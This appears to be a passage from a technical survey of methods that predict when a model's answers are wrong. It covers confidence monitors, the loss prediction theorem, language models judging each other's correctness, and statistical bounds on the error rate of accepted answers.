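The most direct way to train a monitor is to have it predict whether each answer is right or wrong, but these labels carry little information when errors are rare. So Corbière and colleagues trained their monitor, ConfidNet, to predict the true class probability, which is the probability that the base model gave to the correct class. If this probability is above 1/2, the answer is right, because no other class can have a higher one. With K classes, a probability below 1/K means the answer is wrong, because some other class must be above 1/K. Between 1/K and 1/2, the answer can be right or wrong.

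Computing this value requires knowing the correct class, so ConfidNet estimates the value from the base model's internal features. These estimates can be wrong, so the two guarantees do not apply to ConfidNet's scores.

The graded target worked better than right-or-wrong marks in both comparisons that Corbière and colleagues report. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 48.0% to 49.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 49.0% to 50.5% on CamVid, a set of road scenes. With unlimited data, however, the graded target could produce the wrong ranking. Suppose there are two classes. On input A the base model is 99% confident and right 80% of the time, and on input B it is 60% confident and always right. The average true class probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794 for A and 0.6 for B. A monitor that learned these averages exactly would rate the base model as more reliable on A than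 on B, although it makes errors only on A.

ConfidNet ranked errors better than the base model's own confidence on all six combinations of dataset and network, but AUROC improved by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. The area under the precision-recall curve improved by 1.7 to 19.7 points, with the largest gain on MNIST.

*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) describes RED, a method that learns a correction to the base model's confidence. RED labels each right answer 1 and each wrong one 0, then subtracts the confidence to get a residual. At 90% confidence, the residual is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similar training examples, estimates the residual for a new answer from the input and the base model's probabilities. RED adds this estimate to the confidence.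 In the two-group example, the average residual is 0.1 for easy questions and −0.1 for hard ones. If the inputs reveal which group a question belongs to, the scores become 100% and 80%, the true accuracies.

On inputs unlike any in the training data, the estimated correction shrinks towards zero and RED's score approaches the base model's confidence, which may explain why RED rarely did worse than that confidence. On a large collection of small datasets, RED had significantly better average precision for errors than the base model's confidence on 87 datasets and no significant difference on 35. By AUROC, it was better on 61 and worse on one. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, RED's average precision was 49.9%, compared with 47.1% for plain confidence and 45.8% for ConfidNet, which did not repeat its earlier advantage on that dataset.

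The Gaussian process also gives a variance, which tends to be high for unfamiliar inputs. This variance is a useful warning but not a guarantee, because it depends on the process's assumptions. RED learns from the base model's combined training and validation data, and it cannot work if the base model made no errors on that data.

A monitor can also be a full network that doesn't take the base model's output as input. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, call such a monitor a mentor. It takes the same image as the base model and learns to predict whether the base model will be right and what probability it will give each class. Predicting the probabilities helps the mentor learn how the base model classifies images. Without this second task, the mentor's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.9% to 59.3%. Han and Zhang used images from outside the base model's training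 set, training the mentor on 70% of them and testing it on the other 30%.

They found that mentors learned most from adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the base model fail. The table compares their best design, trained only on such images, with flagging an error whenever the base model's confidence is below 70%. ResNet-50 and ViT are image classifiers, tested here on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each figure averages the share of errors flagged and the share of correct answers accepted, so guessing would score 50%. The rows for corrupted and adversarial images each average the results from four ways of altering the images.

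| Images | ResNet-50: mentor | ResNet-50: own confidence | ViT: mentor | ViT: own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3% | 77.5% | 70.9% | 78.3% |
| Corrupted by noise, blur and similar | 69.0% | 73.2% | 65.9% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 71.6% | 56.1% | 74.0% | 49.1% |

The mentor's higher overall average comes entirely from adversarial images. On ordinary and corrupted images, the base model's own confidence detected errors better and needed no second network. A mentor that also received the confidence as an input could at least learn to apply the same confidence threshold.

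The result was different for images of colorectal tissue. On unaltered images, the mentor scored 88.5%, compared with 72.5% for the best of three confidence thresholds. That threshold was 90%, the highest tested. Scores rose steeply as the threshold increased from 50% to 70% to 90%, so a still higher threshold might have narrowed the gap.

### Training for a chosen cost of review

All these monitors are trained to produce a score, and the threshold is chosen afterward. Mohri and colleagues instead include the penalty for a review in the training loss. Let a = +1 if the base model's answer is acceptable and a = −1 if it is wrong, and let r be the monitor's output, with the system accepting the answer when r > 0. The rejection loss uses the same penalties as Chow's rule, 1 for an accepted error and c for a flagged answer, so the best monitor accepts when η(x), the probability that a = +1, is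 above 1 − c.

This loss is hard to minimise directly. A small change to the monitor's parameters usually changes no decision and leaves the loss exactly the same, so gradient-based training gets no signal about which way to move. The problem is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Mohri and colleagues therefore minimise a smooth surrogate that is never smaller than the rejection loss:

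exp((α/2)(r − a)) + c·exp(−βr).

The first term grows as r rises and so discourages acceptance. It is e^α times larger for a wrong answer than for a right one, or about 55 times with their choice of α = 4. The second term discourages flagging. To balance them, β must satisfy

2βc/α = c·e^(α/2) + (1 − c)·e^(−α/2).

The value of r that minimises the expected surrogate loss at an input x is then positive exactly when η(x) > 1 − c, so thresholding the ideal monitor's r at zero gives the same decisions as Chow's rule.

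Real training does not reach that ideal, so Mohri and colleagues also proved a consistency bound. If the monitor's expected surrogate loss exceeds its lowest possible value by ε, then its expected rejection loss exceeds the lowest possible expected rejection loss by at most C√ε, where C depends on α and c.

The paper's formula gives C ≈ 0.71 for α = 4 and c = 0.07, which is too small. Suppose every answer is wrong and the monitor gives each one an r just above zero. It then accepts them all, for a loss of 1 each, while rejecting them would give a loss of 0.07 each, so the excess rejection loss is 0.93. The excess surrogate loss is about 1.01, so under the formula the excess rejection loss should be at most 0.71. The error comes from applying an inequality outside the range in which the paper proves it. A proof without that step shows that C = 0.93 is sufficient for these settings.

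Even the corrected bound guarantees little unless training comes very close to the optimum. Flagging every answer already limits the rejection loss to 0.07, so the bound is useful only when ε is below about 0.006. By comparison, a monitor that outputs zero for every answer has a surrogate loss of about 1 when 11% of answers are wrong.

The bound also concerns expected losses over the whole distribution. It does not limit how far these can differ from the average losses on a finite training set, or give an error rate for accepted answers. Its benchmark is the best of all possible functions, which a particular network may be unable to represent. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives conditions under which similar bounds hold for restricted families of monitors.

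Mohri and colleagues say they know of no such guarantee for the usual cross-entropy loss, but one follows from standard results. Suppose a monitor estimates the chance that an answer is right as q(x) and accepts when q(x) ≥ 1 − c. If it makes the wrong decision, 1 − c lies between q(x) and the true chance η(x), so the mistake raises the expected loss by at most |q(x) − η(x)|. By Pinsker's inequality, the average difference is at most √(ε/2), where ε is now the excess cross-entropy. Both losses therefore lead to the best decisions if training reaches their minimum, and any advantage of the surrogate must come from how training behaves with limited data.

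They tested the method on decontextualization, the task of rewriting a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense alone. They judged 2,000 outputs of a fixed language model by hand, spending several minutes on some, and found 220 (11%) to be wrong. They accepted another 761 even though the added information appeared only in the page's title. The monitor was a second language model that received the passage and the rewritten sentence. In each of four rounds, they trained it on 1,500 of the judged outputs and tested it on the other 500.

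With c = 0.07, the surrogate reduced the error rate among accepted answers to 5.1% at 90.6% coverage. Even a perfect monitor could accept only about 93.6% of answers at an error rate of 5%. A monitor trained with cross-entropy had to reduce coverage to about 64.4% to reach the same error rate. For every 1,000 answers, these figures imply the following:

| Training loss | Errors accepted | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged |
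|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 46 | 64 | 30 |
| Cross-entropy | 33 | 77 | 279 |

The surrogate greatly reduced false alarms but missed 42% of errors, compared with 30% for cross-entropy. Each test split contained only about 55 errors. The built-in threshold of zero was not always good enough, and Mohri and colleagues adjusted it at the two most extreme rejection levels they tested.

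## When a monitor can predict errors better than the model's own confidence

The monitors in the previous section ranked errors better than the base model's confidence on some tasks and worse on others. Chow's rule implies that a monitor can do better only when the base model's confidence doesn't rank answers by their true probability of being correct, or when the monitor has information that the base model lacks.

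### Confidence that is highest where the model guesses

*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) shows how a restricted base model can have misleading confidence. We can illustrate its example with inputs x spread evenly from 0 to 10. Labels are positive or negative with equal probability below 4, always negative from 4 to 6, and always positive above 6.

The base model is linear, so it can only pick a boundary and predict one label on each side. The best choice is to predict positive above 6 and negative below it. The model gets every input above 4 right and half of the inputs below 4 wrong, for an overall error rate of 20%. The usual measure of a linear model's confidence is the input's distance from the boundary. That distance is greatest near 0, where the model's answers are no better than guesses, and smallest near 6, where they are always right.

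| Rule | Coverage | Selective risk | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept if x is more than 2 away from the boundary | 60% | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| Accept if x is above 4 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The confidence threshold withholds only correct answers, so it raises the selective risk. No other threshold on the distance brings the risk below 20%, so recalibration that keeps the order of the scores cannot help. A rule that used the distance in some other way would still treat 3 and 9 alike, because they are equally far from the boundary, even though only the answer at 9 is reliable.

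Cortes and colleagues propose choosing the rule for withholding answers from its own family of functions. In this example the right rule, x > 4, is as simple as the base model, so a monitor doesn't have to be more powerful than the model it checks. This is consistent with Chow's rule, which uses the true probabilities. As x increases, the true probability of a positive label falls from one half to zero and then rises to one, and no linear score can match that.

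Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, make a similar point about models that treat "don't know" as an extra class. In their example, the inputs fill a disc. One line separates the inputs with coin-toss labels from the rest, and a different line separates the two classes within the rest. One linear function for predicting and another for withholding solve the problem perfectly. A single linear model with a "don't know" score withholds an answer only where that score exceeds both class scores. Two lines bound that region, so in general it doesn't match the coin-toss region, which lies on one side of a single line.

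On seven small datasets, Cortes and colleagues compared their approach with a method that thresholds the classifier's score. When both methods withheld the same share of answers, the error rate among accepted answers on a dataset called skin was 3.0% with their approach and 13.5% with thresholding. On another, called pima, the rates were 4.3% and 11.2%. But they trained the classifier and the withholding rule together, so the gain may come partly from a better classifier.

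One of the seven comparisons cannot be right, because it shows more accepted errors when more of the same classifier's answers are withheld. On the australian dataset, the thresholding method withheld 13.6% of answers and got 8.1% of the rest wrong, or 7 accepted errors per 100 inputs. With the threshold moved to withhold 17.2%, the reported error rate is 34.9%, or 29 accepted errors per 100 inputs.

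### The loss prediction theorem

The example shows that a monitor can predict errors better than the model's own confidence, but not how common this is. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a precise sense, a monitor can do this exactly when the model's probabilities fail a multicalibration test.

Let p(x) be a model's probability that an outcome y equals 1. If y = 1 means "the answer is correct", then p(x) is the model's confidence in its answer. Let ℓ(y, p) be a proper loss with values between 0 and 1. The monitor must estimate the loss on each input before anyone knows y.

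The model's own probability already implies an estimate. If y really were 1 with probability p, the expected loss would be

H(p) = p·ℓ(1, p) + (1 − p)·ℓ(0, p).

For squared loss, (y − p)², this is p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues call it the self-entropy predictor and use it as the baseline. A monitor with estimate m has the advantage

A(m) = E[(ℓ − H(p))²] − E[(ℓ − m)²],

which is the amount by which it lowers the squared error of the loss estimate.

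What the monitor can achieve depends on φ, the information it receives. There are three levels, and each has its own form of calibration:

- With the prediction p(x) alone, an advantage means that the model is miscalibrated.
- With the prediction and the input, it means that the model is not multicalibrated.
- With a further representation of the input, it means that the model fails a stronger test, in which the groups can also depend on that representation. The representation may be internal, such as the activations in the model's last layers, or external, such as another model's features or an expert's notes.

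A sufficiently powerful monitor could compute everything in an internal representation from the input by running the base model itself, so access to the representation only saves computation. External information can add something the monitor could not compute from the input, however much computing power it has.

To measure multicalibration error, take a class C of functions c(φ) with values between −1 and 1, and let

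MCE(C, p) = max over c in C of |E[(y − p(x))·c(φ)]|.

This is large if some function in C is positive where the model's probabilities are too low and negative where they are too high. Now let F be a class of monitors with outputs between 0 and 1, and write H′(p) = ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p). For each monitor m in F, put the function c = (m − H(p))·H′(p) into C. The theorem states that

½ · max over F of A(m) ≤ MCE(C, p) ≤ √(max over F′ of A(m)).

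The slightly larger class F′ contains the blends (1 − β)·H(p) + β·m, with β between −1 and 1 and the result clipped to [0, 1]. If a monitor in F has a large advantage, the model has a large multicalibration error, and if that error is large, some monitor in F′ has an advantage.

The left-hand inequality has a short proof. Because y is 0 or 1, the loss equals ℓ(0, p) + y·H′(p), and the baseline equals ℓ(0, p) + p·H′(p). Subtracting gives

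ℓ − H(p) = (y − p)·H′(p).

Write u for this difference and δ for m − H(p), the monitor's departure from the baseline. Then

A(m) = E[u²] − E[(u − δ)²] = 2E[uδ] − E[δ²] ≤ 2E[uδ].

uδ is (y − p)·H′(p)·δ, which is (y − p)·c. So E[(y − p)·c] is at least A(m)/2, and the multicalibration error is at least E[(y − p)·c].

Conversely, a calibration failure can be used to build a monitor. If E[(y − p)·c] = μ > 0, the monitor H(p) + μδ has an advantage of 2μ² − μ²E[δ²], which is at least μ² because δ lies between −1 and 1. Clipping the monitor's output to [0, 1] can only reduce its error. If the expectation is negative, the same argument works with the sign of δ reversed.

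### The theorem in the two-group example

In the two-group example, let y = 1 if the answer is correct. Then p = 0.9 for every question, and with squared loss the baseline is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An easy question is always answered correctly, so its loss is 0.1² = 0.01. A hard question has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. The baseline is off by 0.08 in both groups, so a monitor that predicts the correct value for each group has an advantage of 0.08² = 0.0064.

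Here H′(0.9) = −0.8, so c is 0.064 on easy questions and −0.064 on hard ones. The confidence is 0.1 too low on easy questions and 0.1 too high on hard ones, which gives a multicalibration error of 0.0064. The theorem's lower bound is 0.0032 and its upper bound is √0.0064 = 0.08. The true value lies between them, but the upper bound is more than twelve times the true value. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing whether an advantage exists than for predicting its size.

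Squared loss measures how far the confidence was from the outcome, but an error detector only has to predict whether the answer was wrong. The theorem also covers this case, using the loss 1 − y, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, whatever the confidence. This loss is trivially proper because every stated probability minimises it. The baseline becomes 1 − p, the error probability implied by the model's own confidence. In the example, the baseline is 10% everywhere and the true error rates are 0% and 20%, so the monitor's advantage is 0.1² = 0.01.

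A monitor can have an advantage over the model's confidence without being better at detecting errors. Suppose the model reported 99% confidence for every answer, and a monitor gave every answer a 10% chance of error. The monitor would have an advantage of 0.09² = 0.0081, even though it rated no answer as more likely to be wrong than any other. A fair comparison therefore compares the monitor with recalibrated confidence, or measures ranking directly.

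### Blind spots

With squared loss, a model that puts 50% on every outcome has a loss of exactly 0.25 whatever happens, so no monitor can improve on the baseline, even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose the model has 50% confidence in every answer, but the easy answers are always right and the hard ones always wrong. A monitor trained on squared loss would have nothing to learn, although the errors would be perfectly predictable.

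Gollakota and colleagues show that such a blind spot occurs wherever H′(p) = 0, which means both outcomes have the same loss. For squared loss, H′(p) = 1 − 2p, so calibration failures near 50% get little weight. The size of the weight is 0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.1 at 55%. They suggest auditing a model with several losses that have different blind spots. The loss 1 − y has none, because its H′ is −1 everywhere.

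### What happened on tabular data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public datasets, one about credit card defaults and one about a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six kinds of base model and four kinds of monitor. Each monitor received the input and the base model's prediction, and estimated the base model's squared loss. They measured multicalibration error as the largest smoothed calibration error across predefined groups, 13 in one dataset and 15 in the other. The groups were based on features such as occupation, education and gender.

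All four kinds of monitor had a larger advantage over base models with a higher multicalibration error. Naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees were poorly calibrated, and within each of these models the advantage was greater in the groups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, the advantage was negligible in every group.

These results fit the theorem but do not test its bounds, which involve the error over functions built from the monitors rather than over a fixed list of groups. The more useful finding may be that, on ordinary tabular data, a second model with the same inputs had almost no advantage over a well-trained base model's own confidence, at least in predicting squared loss.

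### Using the monitor to repair the model

The function c in the proof shows where the model's probabilities are wrong and in which direction, so it can also be used to correct them. In the two-group example, adding 1.56 times c to the 90% confidence gives the true accuracies, 100% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, so the monitor no longer predicts errors better than the model's corrected confidence.

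This corrects the probabilities, but the base model still makes its 100 errors. Its answers improve only when the corrected probability favours a different answer. If the questions had two options and the model were right on only 30% of the hard ones, switching its answers to those questions would raise its accuracy on them to 70%. In the example of Cortes and colleagues, no correction can improve the guesses below 4, because the input does not determine the label.

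The repaired model can also fall outside the original family. A linear model plus a correction below 4 is no longer linear, so retraining a linear model would not reproduce it. If nobody can change the base model, the correction has to run alongside it as a separate part. The theorem shows that a monitor's advantage and a better confidence score come from the same knowledge, but not that the base model can acquire that knowledge.

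The theorem has a more direct consequence for networks that use the same internal features to produce two outputs, a prediction and its expected loss. If the loss output is much more accurate than the baseline, the prediction output has failed to use some relevant information in those features. Gollakota and colleagues add that the loss output may still be useful during training, because it can identify regions where the prediction needs to improve.

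### When a separate monitor is still worth having

The clearest case is when the monitor has information that the model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues describe an X-ray screening model trained on data from several hospitals. A hospital that uses it may also have a doctor's observations and the patient's history. The model can be multicalibrated with respect to everything in the image without being multicalibrated with respect to simple functions of the history.

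A monitor with information the base model lacks can detect errors better than any method that uses only the original input. Suppose that, in the two-group example, a record unavailable to the base model marks 200 of the 500 hard cases, including all 100 errors. Flagging those 200 cases gives 80% coverage with no errors. At the same coverage, even the best possible ranking based only on the original input would accept 300 hard cases, about 60 of them errors, for a selective risk of 7.5%.

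A monitor is also useful when retraining the model is impractical. Mao and colleagues point out that a predictor may have taken hours or days to train, so retraining it together with a rule for withholding answers would take too long. They therefore analyse the case where the predictor stays fixed. Mohri and colleagues, who study rewriting sentences, give a different reason to keep the base model fixed. Training the model and the rule together requires judging every answer that a candidate model might give, and there may be many acceptable rewrites that nobody has listed. With a fixed model, people only have to judge the answers it gave.

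Some tasks have no natural confidence score. An image segmentation model outlines an object, and its quality is measured as the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. Gollakota and colleagues cite the Segment Anything Model, which has a separate output that predicts this ratio, because a segmentation model does not necessarily come with a self-entropy estimate.

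### Can one language model predict another's errors?

Language models are a harder case because a monitor might have its own knowledge, while the base model might have information about itself that other models lack. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. They collected written responses to MMLU questions, had another model grade them against the correct answers, and fine-tuned language models to predict the grades. The score was the probability a model gave to "yes" when asked whether a response was, or would be, correct.

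In the first comparison the monitors saw only the question and predicted whether a given model would answer it correctly. Llama 3 70B predicted its own successes and failures with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These two figures say little by themselves. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. The AUROC is more informative:

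| Base model | Monitor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen was the better monitor of both models. When the monitors saw only the question, Qwen led by 0.6 AUROC points on Llama's answers and 3.1 on its own. The larger lead on its own answers could hint at a little self-knowledge, but each test used about 3,500 questions, so chance alone can move an AUROC by about a point. When the monitors also saw the response, Qwen's lead on Llama's answers grew to 8.7 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly. Among five smaller models tested without fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B was the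 best judge of all five, and it judged each of the others better than it judged itself.

They then trained Qwen3 8B on graded responses from eight models. The next table compares this general monitor with a version trained on only one base model's responses and with the base model's own P(True) score. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the calibration error on MMLU. Phi-3-mini and Qwen3 32B were not among the eight models.

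| Base model | Own confidence | Single-model monitor | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807, 0.219 | 0.857, 0.017 | 0.890, 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.707, 0.197 | 0.811, 0.037 | 0.865, 0.029 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584, 0.200 | 0.803, 0.029 | 0.849, 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643, 0.042 | 0.853, 0.026 | 0.876, 0.017 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.861, 0.074 | 0.876, 0.022 | 0.877, 0.029 |

The general monitor ranked answers better than the base model's own score in every case, including for models several times larger than the monitor. However, P(True) from a post-trained model is a weak baseline, as the earlier calibration measurements showed. For Qwen3 32B, whose own score was already good, the monitor improved AUROC by only 1.6 points.

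The general monitor was also trained on eight times as much data as each single-model monitor. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they began to overfit, the difference for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 3.3 points to 1.8. The remaining difference suggests that models tend to fail on similar questions and in similar ways.

Much of the general monitor's success came from reading the response. Its AUROC was 0.781 when given only the question, 0.852 with the chosen option added, and 0.890 with the full response. The way a model phrases and explains an answer is therefore evidence about whether the answer is right.

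Better ranking let the system accept more answers. At a selective risk of 5% on Llama 3 70B's answers, the general monitor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own confidence and 10.8% more than the single-model monitor. The 5% error rate was measured on test questions and is not guaranteed.

The monitor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. Xiao and colleagues trained it on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA. It ranked answers as well as a monitor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but its calibration error was 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the calibration error to 0.031. A developer could therefore keep the monitor but would need new labelled data before trusting its percentages.

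### Do models have privileged access to their own correctness?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of whether their own answers are right. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for knowledge of one's own mental states that outsiders cannot have. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests for this by requiring a model to report on its own state more accurately than a different model with the same outside information. It applies the test to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, because both relied on the style of the text.

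Neither a prompt nor a fine-tuned "yes" directly measures a model's internal state, so using activations might give a different result. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict from the question alone whether a base model would answer correctly. A self-probe used the base model's own activations, and an external probe used a different model's activations on the same question. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

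On full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models might be hiding one. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so if Gemma's activations predict whether Gemma will answer correctly, they will usually predict whether Llama will too. The researchers therefore tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly.

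On these questions, the self-probes did better than the external probes for all three models on all three factual datasets. Their advantage was about 5% of the gap between the best external probe's score and a perfect score. In a further test that added the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, self-probes still did better in most of the factual comparisons, usually by 1.5 to 3.4 points of AUROC averaged over layers. They had no advantage in the early layers, but one appeared and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the signal reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory. In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage, and external probes were usually better on one of the two datasets. It seems that any competent model can detect how difficult a mathematical problem is from the problem itself.

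This is good evidence that some private signal exists, but it overstates how useful the signal is to a monitor. The two models have opposite results on the selected questions, so anything the external probe has learned about the external model's own success makes its predictions worse. This accounts for part of the self-probe's lead. Nobody could select those questions in deployment, because doing so requires knowing which model is right. On the ordinary mix of questions, only Gemma's self-probe had a reliable lead on factual datasets, and that lead was about 2 points.

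Activations can still predict errors much better than a model's usual confidence score. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated any answer, to predict whether its eventual answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

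Kirin then checked simpler explanations. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the activations. The probe detected more than question difficulty, because when it compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. The activations therefore contained information that the confidence score lacked, but most of it was also in the text.

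Evidence from other kinds of self-prediction is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict that behaviour more than explanations by other models did, including stronger models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own or each other's behaviour, and found no advantage for self-prediction. Both studies concern what a model will do, not whether it will be right, and a model could predict its own answer perfectly without detecting that the answer is false.

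A similar problem affects probes. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that a model's judgement of an answer usually agrees with the truth, so correctness labels cannot distinguish a probe that tracks correctness from one that tracks what the model believes. The two probes differ when the model is confidently wrong. The probe that tracks belief would accept the error, while an outside monitor with different knowledge might catch it.

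Whether or not probes benefit from privileged access, they take far less computation than a second language model, because the base model has already computed the activations they read. But they can fail badly outside their training data. *Circe* (2026) tested two published methods that train classifiers on activations, one using prepared answers to questions about common misconceptions and the other using labels built automatically from Wikipedia. On Llama 3 8B's own responses to four benchmarks, their AUROC ranged from 0.458 to 0.575. Even on the benchmark that used the first method's training questions, switching from prepared answers to the model's own brought the classifier close to chance.

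## Guarantees on the error rate of accepted answers

A held-out labelled set can be used to turn a measured error rate, such as the 5% in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, into a bound on selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers. The calculation is the same whether the score comes from a monitor or from the base model.

### One threshold, fixed in advance

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold before looking at the held-out set. The system then accepts m of the held-out answers, and k of those are wrong. If held-out and future examples are independent draws from one distribution, each accepted answer is wrong with the same probability R, which is the true selective risk. The number of errors therefore behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin with bias R. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on R is the value b that solves

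Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate were b. The bound falls below the true rate for at most a share δ of possible held-out sets, and this holds exactly, however small the sample.

With no errors, the solution is b = 1 − δ^(1/m). At δ = 5%, certifying a 2% limit takes at least 149 accepted answers, all correct, and a 0.1% limit takes at least 2,995. Any errors increase the number of answers needed. If 500 accepted answers include four errors, the bound is 1.8%. With five, it is 2.1%, so the threshold fails the 2% limit.

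Developers rarely know the best threshold in advance. If it is too strict, the system withholds answers it could have accepted, and if it is too lax, the test fails. Developers also can't safely try many thresholds on the same data and keep the least strict one that passes, because a bad threshold can pass by luck.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The method that Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed in 2017, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, tries to allow for this luck. It takes n held-out examples, a target error rate and a failure probability δ, and works as follows:

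1. Sort the examples by score.
2. Use the score of the middle example as the threshold, and compute the binomial bound for the answers at or above it, with δ/⌈log₂ n⌉ in place of δ.
3. If the bound is below the target, move to a lower threshold, and otherwise to a higher one, halving the remaining range each time.
4. After ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 examples the search takes 13 steps, so each test uses δ/13. The table gives two of Geifman and El-Yaniv's results on CIFAR-10, for a network with 93.5% accuracy that used its own softmax confidence as the score. They used 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, with δ = 0.1%. The last column, which is not in their paper, applies their formula to the held-out counts.

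| Target | Held-out error rate | Test error rate | Test coverage | Reported bound | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 78.6% | 0.99% | about 1.5% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 84.7% | 1.99% | about 2.5% |

The reported bounds are too low. In the first row, the system accepted 3,911 held-out images and got 31 wrong. If the true error rate were 0.99%, the chance of 31 or fewer errors would be about 12%, not 0.1%. The test error rates were within both targets, but the experiment did not certify a 1% error rate at 79% coverage with 99.9% confidence.

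The proof also has a gap. It applies the binomial bound at each step as if the threshold had been fixed beforehand, then adds up the failure probabilities of the steps. But each threshold is the score of a held-out example, and after the first step, which example is used depends on the number of errors among the answers accepted at earlier thresholds. The search tests only 13 thresholds but could end at any of thousands, and the proof does not account for all of them.

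The gap would close if the search used a list of thresholds fixed in advance and the true selective risk never rose as the threshold got stricter. When such a search first passes a threshold whose true risk is above the target, all its earlier decisions must have been correct. It cannot have failed a threshold that meets the target, because it would then have tested only stricter thresholds, which also meet the target. Correct decisions lead the search along a single path that doesn't depend on the held-out data, so splitting δ among the thresholds on that path is enough.

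Real scores do not always meet the second condition. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right on 85.3% of all questions, but on only 55.1% of the 30% it was most confident about and 11.3% of the top 10%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, still uses the original search unchanged.

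### Testing a fixed list of thresholds

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that needs no assumption about how risk changes with the threshold. The developer chooses N thresholds before seeing the held-out data. For each threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the true selective risk is above the target α. The p-value is the probability of k or fewer errors among m accepted answers if each answer were independently wrong with probability α, so a small p-value is evidence that the risk is within the target.

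The simplest way to combine the tests is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies every threshold whose p-value is at most δ/N. Each threshold that misses the target passes with probability at most δ/N, so the probability that any of them passes is at most δ. The certified thresholds therefore all meet the target simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, and the developer can use the same data to pick the one that accepts the most answers.

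Testing N thresholds instead of one raises the upper bound on the error rate only modestly, because the increase grows with the logarithm of N. For 500 accepted answers with no errors and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.6% for one threshold, 1.5% for 100 and just under 2.0% for 1,001, the number that Angelopoulos and colleagues used in their image classification experiment.

Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ for each test, with no correction for testing several thresholds. It tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually from strictest to laxest, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

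The order of the tests affects coverage but not validity. If the strictest threshold accepts only 50 held-out answers, it cannot pass at a 2% limit even with no errors, and the procedure stops there. With a score like DeepSeek-R1's and a 20% limit, the system could accept every answer, since only 14.7% are wrong, but a sequence that began with the most confident answers would fail at the first test. The Bonferroni correction could still certify the threshold that accepts everything.

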